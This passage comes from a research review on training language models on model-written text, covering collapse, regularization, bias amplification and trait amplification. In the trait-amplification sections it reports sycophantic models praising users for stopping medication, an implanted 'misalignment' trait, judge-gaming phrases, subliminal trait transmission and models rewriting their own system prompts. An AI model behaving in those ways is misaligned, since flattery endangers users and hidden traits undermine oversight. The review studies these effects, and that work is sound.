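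Developers may not train on all the text they have. Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, kept the total amount of training text fixed. With equal amounts of human text, models trained on a mixture of text from all earlier generations did about as well as models trained on text from the latest generation alone, so the older synthetic text apparently added little protection of its own.

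### Eight definitions of collapse

Researchers may disagree about whether a model has collapsed because they define collapse differently. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers on the subject. Under three of them, a model has collapsed if its average loss on real data rises catastrophically, rises at all, or rises without limit. Four others concern the model's output: its variety shrinks to nothing, whole categories of content vanish or blend together, rare content disappears, or content unlike anything in the original data appears. Under the eighth, a model has collapsed if extra training data no longer improves it at the usual rate.

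In one experiment, an image model's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The experimenters counted this as collapse because the error had risen, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues did not, because it had stopped rising.

*Position* doesn't recommend any one of the eight definitions of model collapse. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) has since proposed another, based on what almost certainly happens in a single chain rather than on the average over many. The difference matters for drift, because every chain ends up with only one word while each word's average share across many chains stays the same.

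Schaeffer and colleagues expect that average performance will not fall catastrophically if developers keep adding real and synthetic text to what they already have. They calculate that drift would take trillions of generations to reduce all public text to a single repeated item. They do expect models to lose rare content, but can't say how much or how fast. In the rest of this section, "collapse" means the loss of variety and rare content, the sense closest to regularization.

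### Ten generations of LLaMA-2

None of these measures shows which parts of a language change. Guo and colleagues investigated this with two models of about 7 billion parameters, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B. They started with 50,000 passages from the Pile, a large public collection of text. In each of ten generations, the current model wrote 50,000 new passages, and the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on them, so changes could pass to the next generation only through the text. They ran each version of the experiment five times with different random seeds.

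The table shows results for LLaMA-2 at the default temperature of 0.8. The last column comes from chains in which a filter removed the worst 30% of passages in every generation.

| Measure | Original text | Generation 3 | Generation 10 | Generation 10, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular word forms, English | 62% | 69% | 87% | 71% |
| Regular word forms, German | 48% | 53% | 70% | 55% |
| Regular word forms, Turkish | 71% | 77% | 91% | 79% |
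| Different words in use | 28,412 | 23,247 | 14,209 | 22,847 |
| Score for compositional structure | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.48 |

The English figures for word forms come from 200 verbs, half of them irregular. Rare irregular forms disappeared first, with "wrung" becoming "wringed" by the third generation. "Went" lasted much longer, but by the tenth generation one model wrote, "He goed to the store and bought groceries." Mistral changed in the same ways, slightly more slowly.

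Rare constructions also lost the largest share of their entropy. Guo and colleagues counted 50 types of sentence structure and divided them into four groups by frequency. By the tenth generation, the rarest group had kept 32% of its original entropy and the most common group 88%. Constructions that depend on the conversation around them, such as "It was Anna who called", took about four generations on average to lose half their entropy, while basic grammatical patterns took almost nine.

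The paper argues that ordinary model collapse can't explain the order in which constructions disappeared, because collapse would damage them all equally. But chance and low-temperature sampling both remove rare constructions first, and more common constructions tended to last longer (a correlation of 0.73). A better test would compare equally common constructions that differ in how much they depend on conversation.

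The comparison with human data is weaker than it looks. Guo and colleagues report that the models' loss of variety closely matches Morgan and Levy's human curve, with an R² of 0.94 and similar slopes of −8.0 and −7.2. But according to their graph's caption, the R² measures how well a line fits the models' own results. Common phrases had lost the most variety in Morgan and Levy's data, whereas rare constructions lost the most in these chains. The paper also cites Hudson Kam and Newport for similar regularization in adults, but most of those adults matched what they heard unless the language had very many rival forms.

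### Why structure rose and then fell

The score for compositional structure measures whether sentences with similar meanings also have similar forms. A program compares pairs of sentences, first by who does what to whom and then by grammatical structure. "The cook gave a plate to the waiter" and "Anna gave a letter to Paul" are alike in both respects. The score is the correlation between the two kinds of similarity across many pairs.

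Guo and colleagues consider the rise and fall of this score their most important result. In human transmission chains, Kirby and colleagues found that learning alone simplifies a language until it is no longer expressive, while the need to communicate preserves useful structure. Guo and colleagues predict the same course for models, with structure increasing at first as the text becomes simpler, then decreasing because nobody needs to understand it. They say ordinary collapse would produce only a decline.

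Sharpening could also produce the early rise. English speakers can say either "gave a letter to Paul" or "gave Paul a letter". If a model stops using one of these forms, sentences with similar meanings will more often have the same form, and the score will rise. The score will fall again if the model later loses the ability to express differences in meaning.

The researchers tried to rule out a related explanation, that the first few generations merely clean up inconsistencies in the original text. They started another set of chains with 50,000 passages from an artificial grammar in which every verb was regular and every role in a sentence had a fixed position. The score began at 0.52, reached 0.54 in the third generation and fell to 0.33 by the tenth.

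The fall is clear, but the rise that should rule out cleaning up is only 0.02. Single runs in the main experiment differed by more than that, with final scores ranging from 0.29 to 0.33 across five runs. The original LLaMA-2 had also learned ordinary English before it saw the artificial passages, so its first continuations could have brought back some of the alternatives that the grammar left out, and later generations could then have dropped them.

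### Runs at a temperature of 1.0

The results above from Guo and colleagues all come from text sampled at a low temperature. Guo and colleagues treat temperature as a bottleneck, like the limited number of examples a human learner hears. But a small sample can favour either form by chance, while a low temperature always favours the likelier one.

The researchers also ran the experiment at other temperatures:

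| LLaMA-2 after ten generations | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 0.8 | Temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular word forms, English | 92% | 87% | 81% |
| Entropy of constructions (bits) | 2.61 | 3.14 | 3.52 |
| Score for compositional structure | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Generation with the highest score | 2 | 3 | 4 |

At a temperature of 1.0, the share of regular word forms still rose by 19 points, about three quarters of the rise at 0.8. The structure score fell by 0.04, compared with 0.10 at 0.8. The lower temperature therefore accounts for much of the damage to structure but only about a quarter of the regularization.

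However, the default settings also included nucleus sampling, and the paper doesn't mention turning it off for the runs at 1.0, so those runs may still have involved some sharpening. Repeating each experiment five times doesn't correct for this, because all five runs share the sampler's bias.

Drayson and colleagues tested a wider range of samplers. Like Guo and colleagues, they started each generation from the original model, but they used two smaller models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2, and retrained them on synthetic text for nine rounds. The table shows their diversity score, which is higher when a text repeats its own phrases less. Human text scored 88.8.

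| Sampler | SmolLM2 at the start | SmolLM2 after nine rounds | GPT-2 at the start | GPT-2 after nine rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, all tokens allowed | 90.8 | 91.6 | 94.9 | 99.8 |
| Nucleus sampling (95%) | 87.4 | 47.4 | 92.3 | 86.7 |
| Only the 50 likeliest tokens | 82.6 | 57.4 | 84.6 | 70.2 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 83.0 | 24.4 | 87.8 | 25.1 |

SmolLM2 kept all its diversity when the sampler didn't change its probabilities. Nucleus sampling by itself nearly halved the diversity score, so it could also have caused much of what Guo and colleagues saw at a temperature of 1.0. Of the four settings, a temperature of 0.9 lowered the score the most, although it changes a 60/40 split only to about 61/39 in one step.

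GPT-2 with unaltered sampling deteriorated without sharpening. Its text became more varied than human writing, but its score on a measure of similarity to human text fell from 90 to 7. Its errors seem to have built up from one generation to the next because no sampler removed unlikely tokens. SmolLM2, a newer and better model, fell only from 91 to 84 on the same measure.

Sampling explains "goed" least well. LLaMA-2 learned English from text in which "went" is almost universal, so sharpening should favour "went". For verbs whose regular form is already more common, such as "dreamed" beside "dreamt", sharpening should make the text more regular, which would fit the higher share of regular forms at lower temperatures. But if forms like "goed" were accumulated errors, they should be more common at higher temperatures, where the overall share of regular forms was lower. Either the models have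 a real bias towards regular endings, or something else in the repeated fine-tuning produces forms like "goed". Runs with all tokens allowed, and with results reported for each verb, would help to show which.

### Filtering what the next model reads

To test the role of communication, Guo and colleagues varied how much text they kept between generations. They kept all of it, a random 70% of the passages, or the 70% that a larger model, LLaMA-2-13B, rated highest. The larger model rated passages on whether a reader could answer questions from them, whether their statements were consistent, and whether a summary preserved their meaning.

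The random filter had no detectable effect, and the structure score still fell to 0.33. With the quality filter, the score ended at 0.48, higher than in the original text. Replacing the judge with Flan-T5-XL, a model from a different family, gave almost the same score, 0.47.

This is good evidence that selecting passages can prevent much of the damage, and that merely discarding some of them can't. It is weaker evidence that communication is the reason. The paper acknowledges that no reader responded to the text, and a judge that has learned from large amounts of human writing may simply favor passages that resemble it. The results for verbs suggest that it does. The quality filter kept the share of regular forms down to 71%. A preference for normal English would explain this, but a need to be understood wouldn't, because "wringed" is as easy to understand as "wrung".

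Drayson and colleagues selected training text by origin instead of quality. They trained a detector to estimate whether a passage was machine-written, then sampled passages at random, giving more weight to those that looked human-written. When half of the available text was human-written, this prevented the decline in both GPT-2 and SmolLM2. The resulting models also did better than models trained on the human text alone, though they had more examples to learn from, which may account for some of the gain.

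The detector was right about 86% of the time on subjects and a model absent from its training data, so it matters which texts it gets wrong. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026) warn in *Position* that such detectors may mistake unusual human language for machine text and remove the rare forms that developers are trying to save. They cite an older filter with a similar effect. The creators of a widely used collection of web text discarded every page that contained any of about 400 offensive words, which also removed pages by people who had reclaimed some of those words.

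### Whose language disappears first

Jarvis and colleagues argue that collapse will first reach low-resource communities, meaning those that have little text online or lack the money and computing power to collect data and train models. Their languages and dialects are already rare in a multilingual training set, so a process that removes rare content will affect them more than it affects English.

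Poorer communities may also have a larger share of synthetic text. Generating text is now cheap everywhere, but producing and collecting human text is still expensive. If the amount of machine-written text in a language depends mainly on how many people use the tools, while the amount of human text depends on wealth, poorer communities will have more machine text for each page of human text. They may even need to generate text in their own language to keep its share of the training data from shrinking. *Losing our Tail, Again* (Vanmassenhove, 2025) cites evidence that much of the multilingual web is already machine translation.

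The direct evidence is still limited. Jarvis and colleagues used GPT-2 to measure how predictable sentences in several languages were, then added thousands of generated sentences to each language's sample. The less predictable languages shifted most towards the others, with the largest changes in Swedish and Polish. But a model's own text is normally predictable to that model, so if GPT-2 generated the added sentences, they would shift the least predictable languages most even without any retraining. Jarvis and colleagues describe the result as preliminary.

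They also object that the estimate of trillions of generations assumes more text than many languages have. In its formula, the time to total collapse is proportional to the amount of text. Collapse would come a million times sooner for a language with a billion words online than for one with a quadrillion, but it would still take millions of generations. For small languages, too, the more immediate danger is the loss of particular forms, along with any changes that sharpening and translation make to the forms that survive.

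Vanmassenhove gives an example from machine translation. English "president" can refer to a man or a woman, but French distinguishes "président" from "présidente". In experiments from 2021, translation systems used the masculine form disproportionately, and the feminine plural "présidentes" disappeared. A system without that form can't correctly translate a sentence about several women presidents.

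Languages with many forms of each word should be more vulnerable, because the same number of examples is spread over more forms. The results from Guo and colleagues neither confirm nor refute this. Regular forms increased by 25 points in English, 22 in German and 20 in Turkish, but Turkish started closer to the maximum. None of the three is a small language, and the tests of rare constructions covered only English.

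All of these experiments used models that are small by current standards. Collapse may not be milder in larger models, since *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) cites several studies in which larger models or datasets made it worse.

### When regularity helps

Some loss of variation may be useful, since a language with fewer exceptions is easier to learn from limited data. Jarvis and colleagues discuss the possibility that removing rare content removes more errors than truths, because statements can be wrong in many different ways. As with the chess models, this would work only for scattered errors, not for a mistake or stereotype that most sources share.

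*Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* offers some theoretical support with a mathematical model in which successive learners trained on generated data can settle on a structured set of patterns instead of deteriorating. The learners are deep linear networks, which are much simpler than language models, and according to the paper, the theory still has to be extended to nonlinear networks.

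Guo and colleagues ran a more practical test, giving each generation a standard benchmark that requires working out the logical structure of new sentences. LLaMA-2's accuracy rose from 34% to 39% after three unfiltered generations, then fell to 21% by the tenth. With the quality filter, it reached 44% in the fifth generation and was still 41% in the tenth. A few rounds of training on its own text seem to have helped the model, and the filter preserved most of the benefit.

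Vanmassenhove accepts that other researchers may see flatter language as more standardized or more efficient, but argues that human languages became regular without becoming poor. The paper cites an estimate, based on millions of digitized books, that the vocabulary of English grew by more than 70% in fifty years. People kept inventing words, and a regular grammar made the new words easy to use. Losing a form also matters more when the form carries information. Replacing "wrung" with "wringed" loses only a familiar word, but replacing "présidentes" with "présidents" removes the information that the presidents are women.

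## Experiments on values, personas and social biases over repeated training

Training on model-written text can change both the verb forms a model uses and how it treats people. If a model flatters its users, a new model trained on its answers may flatter more, less or about as much. Trait amplification occurs when one generation of models expresses a value, persona or bias more strongly than the generation before it.

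Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested seven traits and found that most persisted or faded. An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing, as with rounding a number to the nearest integer. Several other studies found that biases grew, but those studies mostly tracked biases the models already had, whereas Roe and colleagues implanted the traits they tested.

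### Seven implanted traits

The seven traits were a mystical, effusive tone that the researchers call "bliss", superstitious optimism ("lucky"), hopelessness, sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery), misanthropy, pessimism about shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, and "misalignment", which the models learned from examples of risky financial advice.

For each trait, the researchers fine-tuned a model on a small set of examples that another model had written in the right style. This seeded model answered questions about everyday dilemmas, and its answers became the training data for the next model. In the main experiments, every round started again from the original model, so the trait could pass from one round to the next only through the text. The researchers used Qwen3-4B, a small model, and the much larger Llama 3.3 70B.

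GPT-4o-mini judged each model's answers to 12 questions per trait, scoring them from 1 to 100, once for the trait and once for coherence. A chain counted as amplifying if any model from the fourth round onwards scored at least 15 points above the seeded model. The researchers chose 15 points to exceed the random variation in the judge's scores. The rule counts a brief spike as amplification, and it can miss growth in a chain that starts near the top of the scale.

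Small changes in the amount of data could reverse the result. With 24 seed examples and 30 or 40 new answers per round, the lucky trait grew stronger. With 26 seed examples, it faded almost to nothing by the sixth round. More data made the outcome steadier but didn't make traits grow. With 250 or 1,000 answers per round, the bliss score stayed roughly constant, and in some chains the trait lasted for 20 rounds.

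The researchers then repeated some of the chains with the same settings but new random numbers. They reused the original seeded model in half of the repeats and trained a new one in the other half.

| Trait | Repeats that amplified, same seeded model | Repeats that amplified, new seeded model |
|---|---|---|
| Hopelessness | 20 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Hopelessness, weights carried over | 16 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
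| Sycophancy | 5 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Bliss | 2 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Lucky | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Pessimism about Nvidia | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Total | 43 of 170 (25.3%) | 1 of 170 (0.6%) |

The 0.6% figure may understate how common amplification is. For hopelessness, the score rose steeply with the number of seed examples, from 5 with 14 examples to 40 with 16 and 80 with 18. Because of this steep rise, a new seeded model often failed to pick up the trait at all, so the chain had nothing to amplify. The 25.3% figure is also unrepresentative, because hopelessness accounts for 36 of the 43 cases.

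Roe and colleagues also trained models on free-form documents instead of answers to questions, to imitate training on web pages. Only 12 of 270 chains amplified a trait. In Qwen3-32B, bliss and misalignment both grew with 30 documents per round but not with 50. Some cases of amplification persisted when the training settings changed, so they weren't all accidents of a single run.

All of these datasets are tiny compared with those used in pretraining. The researchers saw little further effect from ten or a hundred times as many examples, but they acknowledge that this may not hold at full scale.

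### When the weights carry over

Amplification was much more reliable with preference training by DPO. In each pair of responses, the preferred one came from the latest model and the rejected one from the original model. This simulates a company whose users always prefer its newest model. No users judged the responses, so the experiment doesn't show whether real users have this preference.

When each round continued from the previous round's weights, the lucky and bliss traits rose strongly over a wide range of settings, in some runs to an extreme. Misanthropy rose moderately, and misalignment hardly rose. Traits also grew when the rejected responses came from the model two rounds back instead of the original model. When every round restarted from the original model, traits mostly did not grow. The one exception used 600 pairs per round and a learning rate that stayed high throughout, and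 its scores stopped rising after the second round.

Roe and colleagues conclude that amplification needs continual training, and suggest that developers limit how many rounds of DPO build on one another. But according to the preference-training formula, restarting from the original model each round should only slow the growth. Suppose the original model gives a superstitious answer 10% of the time and the seeded model 20%, and that β is 0.4, the highest value in the experiment. If every round reached the optimum, a chain that carried its weights over would go from 20% to 65% and then to more than 99.9%, while a restarted chain would go to 46% and then to 95%.

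We can see why by measuring how much higher the log-odds of a superstitious answer are in the latest model than in the original. Each round multiplies this difference by 1 + 1/β if the weights carry over, and by 1/β if they don't. Both factors are greater than 1 whenever β is below 1, so the difference grows each round.

The restarted chains probably stayed flat because each round was too short to come near the optimum. Most rounds made a single pass over 40 to 160 pairs at a low learning rate, and models in the early rounds still scored close to the original. These small changes add up when the weights carry over between rounds, but restarting discards them each time. The exception with 600 pairs fits this explanation. Restarting worked as a safeguard in these experiments, but it may not work for a developer who trains longer in each round.

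### Stronger traits and worse text

In the fine-tuning experiments, text quality usually fell as a trait grew stronger. By the end of one lucky chain, the judge gave the model a nearly perfect score for luckiness, although its answers were mostly strings of luck-related emojis. Hopeless models apologized over and over or repeated the question back. In document training, the misaligned model's sentences became short and repetitive.

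Roe and colleagues see this as a natural defence. A model that answers in emojis is not much use, and its developer would quickly notice the problem. This argument holds for the lucky and hopeless models, but the sycophantic ones are a troubling exception. In the chains where sycophancy grew, the models gave formulaic but still fluent answers, and praised users for stopping their medication or replacing surgery with essential oils. Sycophancy is also the trait users seem most likely to reward.

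Preference training did less damage. Coherence scores usually stayed high while the trait grew, though the average sentence became much shorter by the fourth round. One bliss model wrote, "You aren't the storm. You're the shore." The researchers also measured the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step. It rose at first along with the lucky trait, and fell sharply only in the three runs where coherence dropped too. A persona can therefore grow stronger while the text becomes less predictable, so trait amplification doesn't always involve the loss of variety that regularization does.

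The near-perfect score for emojis is a reason to be cautious about the judge. *Disposition Distillation at Small Scale* (Sadasivan, 2026) describes a worse failure. A small model seemed to improve by 33.9 points on a test of how well it handled uncertainty, but the gain disappeared when the judge scored both versions under the same instructions. The model had learned phrases such as "let me reconsider" without getting better at correcting its mistakes. Roe and colleagues avoided inconsistent scoring by using the same judge and questions throughout each chain, but a judge can still give a high score for the style of a trait when the trait itself is missing.

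### Political bias in GPT-2

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification*, tracked a political leaning that nobody had deliberately trained into the model. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on 1,518 American news articles, split equally among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The model then wrote continuations of passages from the same articles, and they trained the next model on these continuations. They labelled the output with a classifier they had trained on other news articles.

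Before any fine-tuning, the classifier labelled 46.8% of GPT-2's articles as right-leaning and 47.9% as centrist. Training on the balanced articles raised the right-leaning share to 53.7%. Retraining on model output raised it to 67.6% by the sixth generation, and then it levelled off. The centrist share stayed at about 35% during retraining, so right-leaning articles must have replaced almost only left-leaning ones, which nearly vanished.

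The text generation method probably contributed a good deal. Wang and colleagues used deterministic generation to make the results reproducible, so the model always gave the same continuation for a given prompt, which is close to maximizing.

In a second experiment, the first model learned only from centrist articles. The centrist share rose from 72.9% to 88.2% over ten generations. In both experiments, the leaning that grew already had a majority in the first fine-tuned model, as we would expect from repeated sharpening.

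Mixing original data back in limits a bias only if that data is less biased than the model. In the first experiment, the real articles were balanced, and keeping a random tenth of them in every round brought the right-leaning share down to 41.9%. In the second, the real articles were all centrist, so keeping a tenth of them could only reinforce that leaning. It kept the text readable but didn't stop the rise in centrist articles.

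The classifier's labels are less reliable for degraded text. It was about 92% accurate on real articles by a standard measure, but the models' output soon became repetitive. One example started as a left-leaning article about Donald Trump's immigration policy. The first fine-tuned model repeated whole sentences and changed the word "undocumented" to "illegal" when describing immigrants. Wang and colleagues interpreted this version as a move to the right, but the classifier labelled it centrist with more than 99% confidence. The second experiment is more convincing on this point because the centrist share grew even when the text stayed readable.

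Wang and colleagues also argue that different neurons cause the bias and the decline in quality. Of the 9,216 GPT-2 neurons they examined, 3,243 had weights that changed in step with the bias and 1,033 had weights that changed in step with quality. The two groups shared 389 neurons, and unrelated groups of those sizes would share about 364 by chance. This suggests that the two changes are unrelated, but not that separate sets of neurons cause them. In the 2025 version of the paper, they add simulations in which bias grows without any sampling error, as it does under repeated sharpening.

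### Gender, occupation and faces

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, 2026) compared how restarted and continued training affected a bias that a model already had. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on about 28,000 human-written biographies of people in 28 occupations. In some chains, the model then wrote new endings for the biographies, and in others it wrote whole biographies when given three human-written examples. Each chain ran for five rounds.

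The occupation gap in the table measures how unequally a model recognizes the occupations of men and women. For example, a model may identify female nurses more reliably than male ones. SoFA is a separate test of gender stereotypes, and MMLU is a general knowledge test on which guessing scores 25%.

| Training | Occupation gap, round 1 | Occupation gap, round 5 | SoFA bias, round 5 | MMLU, round 5 |
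|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human biographies only (starting point) | 13.2 | n/a | 0.51 | 42% |
| New endings, weights carried over | 15.8 | 19.4 | 1.02 | 32% |
| Whole biographies, weights carried over | 16.4 | 13.5 | 0.71 | 25% |
| New endings, restarted | 17.5 | 17.9 | 0.66 | 39% |
| Whole biographies, restarted | 16.4 | 18.9 | 0.73 | 37% |

The researchers say that fairness declines before the model's general ability does. The first round supports this, since the occupation gap widened in all four chains while MMLU scores barely moved. The evidence from later rounds is less clear, because one chain lost all its measurable general knowledge, yet its occupation gap returned almost to where it had started. The gap moved by three or four points between some consecutive rounds, so small differences are weak evidence. A third test of stereotypes showed no steady trend.

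The paper also reports that the models' predictions of text improved while bias grew. But it measured the predictions on each round's own training text, which had become more predictable, so the improvement doesn't show that the models were getting better.

Image models can lose a minority group entirely. In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) built chains of classifiers, each trained on labels the previous one had assigned, and chains of image generators, each trained on the previous one's pictures. The generators eventually converged on the majority. On a standard dataset of celebrity faces, combining the two kinds of chain reduced accuracy by 15% and eliminated the minority group. Bias could appear even when the original dataset was unbiased.

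Wyllie and colleagues also simulated a remedy in which they trained each model on batches selected to represent all the groups. This reduced the harm, but someone has to decide which groups to track.

When a classifier exaggerates a majority by always reporting its top choice, the next classifier is trained on the exaggerated labels as if they were correct. Taori and Hashimoto found in *Data Feedback Loops* that how much a bias grows depends closely on whether a model's outputs behave like samples from its training data. This helps explain the results for GPT-2, whose deterministic outputs did not behave like samples.

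### Traits that travel through unrelated data

A trait can pass from one model to another through text that never mentions it. Roe and colleagues cite Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), who call this "subliminal learning". In one of their experiments, a model with a preference for owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers developed the same preference. The effect did not appear when the two models were built on different base models.

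So a developer can't be sure of stopping a trait by deleting every passage that expresses it. But this is evidence of transmission, not amplification. A student can acquire a preference for owls that is weaker than its teacher's, and over a longer chain the preference could fade away. To show amplification, an experiment would have to find that the preference grows stronger from teacher to student over several generations. In the restarted chains of Roe and colleagues, every model started from the same original, which should have allowed hidden transmission, but most traits still didn't grow.

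### Loops without retraining

Some patterns build up without any change to a model's weights. Anthropic described one in its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, which reports the company's tests of the model. When two copies of the model talked to each other without a particular task, they usually turned to the nature of consciousness. They then exchanged thanks and spiritual reflections, and some conversations ended in emojis or near silence. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor and said it had not trained the model to behave this way.

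The pattern looks like a built-in leaning because nobody prompted it, though perhaps not a strong leaning towards mysticism itself. Each copy reads the whole conversation before it replies, so a mild habit of answering warmth with slightly more warmth could build up over many turns. The same habit might hardly show in a conversation with a person, who would eventually change the subject or leave.

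Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, studied models that repeatedly rewrote their own system prompts, the instructions a model reads before a conversation. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro, each started with an empty prompt. A model could draft a new prompt, test it in conversations, and then adopt it or stop. Each version also left a note for the next. In each of the 54 runs, the model was told to become better, to become happier, or to do whatever it chose.

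Clarity, curiosity and honesty appeared as values in most runs of every model, and were already in the first prompts. No model adopted deception or the pursuit of power as a value. Stroganov also asked five of the models about their values without any rewriting loop. The prompts that each of these models had written for itself were closer to its own answers than to any other model's answers.

The models differed more in when they stopped. Both Claude models responded in every run that no further changes were needed, while GPT-4o did so in only one of nine runs. One GPT-4o run produced 101 versions, each presented as an improvement. A blind comparison of answers from 20 pairs of consecutive versions in GPT-4o's runs found no reliable difference in any pair.

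Some prompts did escalate. When GPT-5.1 was told to make itself happier, it kept adding permissions to enjoy its existence, and one prompt reached about 2,800 words. Under the same instruction, Gemini invented a series of personas, each of which criticized the one before, and returned to similar personas every four or five versions. Because the instruction to become happier applied at every step, these runs are more like preference training, which pushes repeatedly in one direction, than like simple copying.

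Stroganov's study measured the content of the prompts, not how the models behaved. Every run began with an empty prompt, so the study can't show whether a value that someone else had written into the first prompt would have survived.

### A pull towards the model's own leanings

The convergence theorem suggests how to reconcile these results. If every round restarts from the same base model, and that model acts as a prior, the chain should drift towards the base model's tendencies. An implanted trait would fade, because the base model rarely shows it. A native trait could grow, but only if the starting text showed less of it than the base model does, and only up to the base model's level.

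Several results fit the theorem. In restarted fine-tuning, most implanted traits faded or stayed about the same, and they lasted longer when each round used more data, as the theorem predicts. Stroganov's models stayed close to values they already had. The bias that Ren and colleagues planted in their prompts grew over the generations, but every prompt contained it, so each new learner started with it.

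The same idea might explain why two experiments that carried the weights over had different results. Roe and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on its own documents and found no amplification of implanted traits, while Proskurina and colleagues did something similar with biographies and found that an existing gender bias mostly increased. But the theorem doesn't cover either experiment, because the learner changes from round to round. The two studies also used different models, data and tests.

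The GPT-2 results don't fit the prediction. The right-leaning share went far past the original model's 46.8% instead of returning to it, and the centrist share, the original model's largest, didn't grow in the first experiment. In the second, the centrist share moved away from GPT-2's original level. The prediction doesn't apply if the weights carried over between rounds, and Wang and colleagues don't make clear whether they did. Even if each round restarted from the original GPT-2, deterministic generation could have overwhelmed the pull of the prior.

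The restarted biography chains are also hard to explain as a pull towards the model's own leanings. The model's occupation gap was 10.3 before it had read any of the biographies and 13.2 after it had read the human ones, but both restarted chains ended near 18 or 19. Such a pull should have kept them closer to 10.3 or 13.2. A return to the prior also wouldn't explain the complete loss of a minority in the image experiments, unless that minority had almost no probability under the models' prior to begin with.

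Hopelessness is the hardest of the implanted traits to explain. Qwen3-4B originally scored about 2 and Llama about 4.5, yet some chains reached scores above 80, and most repeats with the same seeded model amplified the trait again. The chains may have moved towards a different native weakness, the tendency of language models to get stuck in repetition when their text deteriorates. A judge may well give a high hopelessness score to a model that keeps repeating "I'm sorry".

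So the idea explains why implanted traits usually fade in restarted chains, but not why native biases exceed their original level. For that to happen, something else must push in the same direction every time, such as a sampler that favours likely text or a classifier that reports only its top choice. In preference training, the choice of preferred responses provides this push, and it can also make an implanted trait grow.

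### An experiment that would decide

The existing experiments can't separate these explanations because they start on only one side of the original model's level of a trait. Roe and colleagues seeded their models to show more of the trait than the original did, so a return to the original level always looked like decay. A better test would start some chains below that level and others above it.

Sycophancy would be a suitable trait, since both of the original models already scored between 20 and 23 for it. Suppose that a model flatters the user in 20% of its answers. An experimenter could fine-tune one copy to do so in 5% of answers and another in 60%, then run a restarted chain from each. The possible explanations predict different average results:

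| What drives the chain | Chains that start at 5% | Chains that start at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| A pull towards the model's own leanings | Rise towards 20% | Fall towards 20% |
| Faithful copying | Stay near 5% | Stay near 60% |
| Sharpening of the majority | Fall towards 0% | Rise towards 100% |

The first set of chains should sample at a temperature of 1 with all tokens allowed, so that the sampler adds no bias of its own. A second set at a lower temperature would show how much sharpening it takes to overcome the base model's native leaning. The experimenter should also repeat the chains with another base model that flatters users in, say, 40% of its answers. If native leanings matter, those chains should end near 40%, even though they start from the same two levels of flattery.

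Each condition would need several independently seeded models, because some of Roe and colleagues' results depended on one particular seeded model. The experimenter should also have people read a sample of the answers to check that a high score reflects flattery rather than compliments that no longer make sense.

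## Observations of released models and public text

Chains like these may already exist outside the laboratory, because companies train new models partly on web pages that earlier models helped write. But companies also change many other things between releases, so if a trait grew stronger from one release to the next, that alone would not show that training on earlier models' text caused it.

### A quarter of web pages

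*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of web pages in August 2026 contained text that a model had generated or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and has grown by 8.1 points a year since then. The researchers ran programs that detect machine-written text on a sample of 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Pages from before 2022, when models wrote almost nothing online, helped them estimate how often the programs wrongly flagged human writing.

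Earlier studies covered narrower parts of the web. Visokay and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Dolezal and colleagues, which found a large rise in machine-written text on newly archived English pages between 2022 and mid-2025. They also cite the firm Graphite, which found that the machine-written share of newly published English articles barely changed from early 2025 to early 2026. Graphite's finding may be consistent with the newer estimate, because even if models write a constant share of new pages, their share of all pages rises as new pages join the older, mostly human ones.

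Machine-written text appeared on 11.6% of pages from the sites with the most important links from other sites, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and on 27.5% of pages from the least connected sites, many of which belong to small businesses and local organizations. The share was also higher in English than in other languages. Jarvis and colleagues expected machine text to make up a larger share in poorer communities' languages. The comparison with English doesn't refute them, because it groups all other languages together, including those of rich countries.

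The share of machine text in a model's training data could be higher or lower than 24%. A developer who favours well-known sites will collect less machine text, while one who deliberately generates training text will have more.

A loop of this size might have little effect on a common pattern. Suppose that a quarter of each model's training text comes from the previous model, sampled at a temperature of 0.8, and that the rest keeps its original 60/40 split between two forms. The models' use of the common form settles at about 63%. A model trained only on the original text and sampled in the same way would use it 62% of the time, so the loop adds only about one point. Even if every model always used the common form, that form would make up no more than 70% of the training text (0.75 × 60% + 25%).

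This limit depends on the other three quarters of the text staying the same. It would not hold if people started to write, or think, more like the models.

### Words that spread after ChatGPT

Vanmassenhove cites a 2024 study in which Kobak and colleagues examined abstracts in PubMed, a database of biomedical research. Words such as "delve", "crucial" and "significant" suddenly became much more common after chatbots became publicly available, and these changes were larger than those the pandemic caused.

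This is good evidence that models have changed scientific writing, but word counts can't show whether researchers pasted in a chatbot's sentences or picked up its vocabulary. The counts also cover only the half of the loop in which models affect human text. To complete the loop, a later model would have to use "delve" more often because it was trained on these abstracts. A developer could break the loop for that word by training the model not to overuse it, even if the abstracts stayed in the training data.

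### The lock-in hypothesis

People may pick up beliefs as well as words from models. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) suggests that models learn people's beliefs, repeat them back with added authority, and then learn the strengthened beliefs from people's messages. The paper uses "lock-in" for the point at which one set of beliefs has become dominant and persistent. It supports the hypothesis with a mathematical model, a simulation and data from real users.

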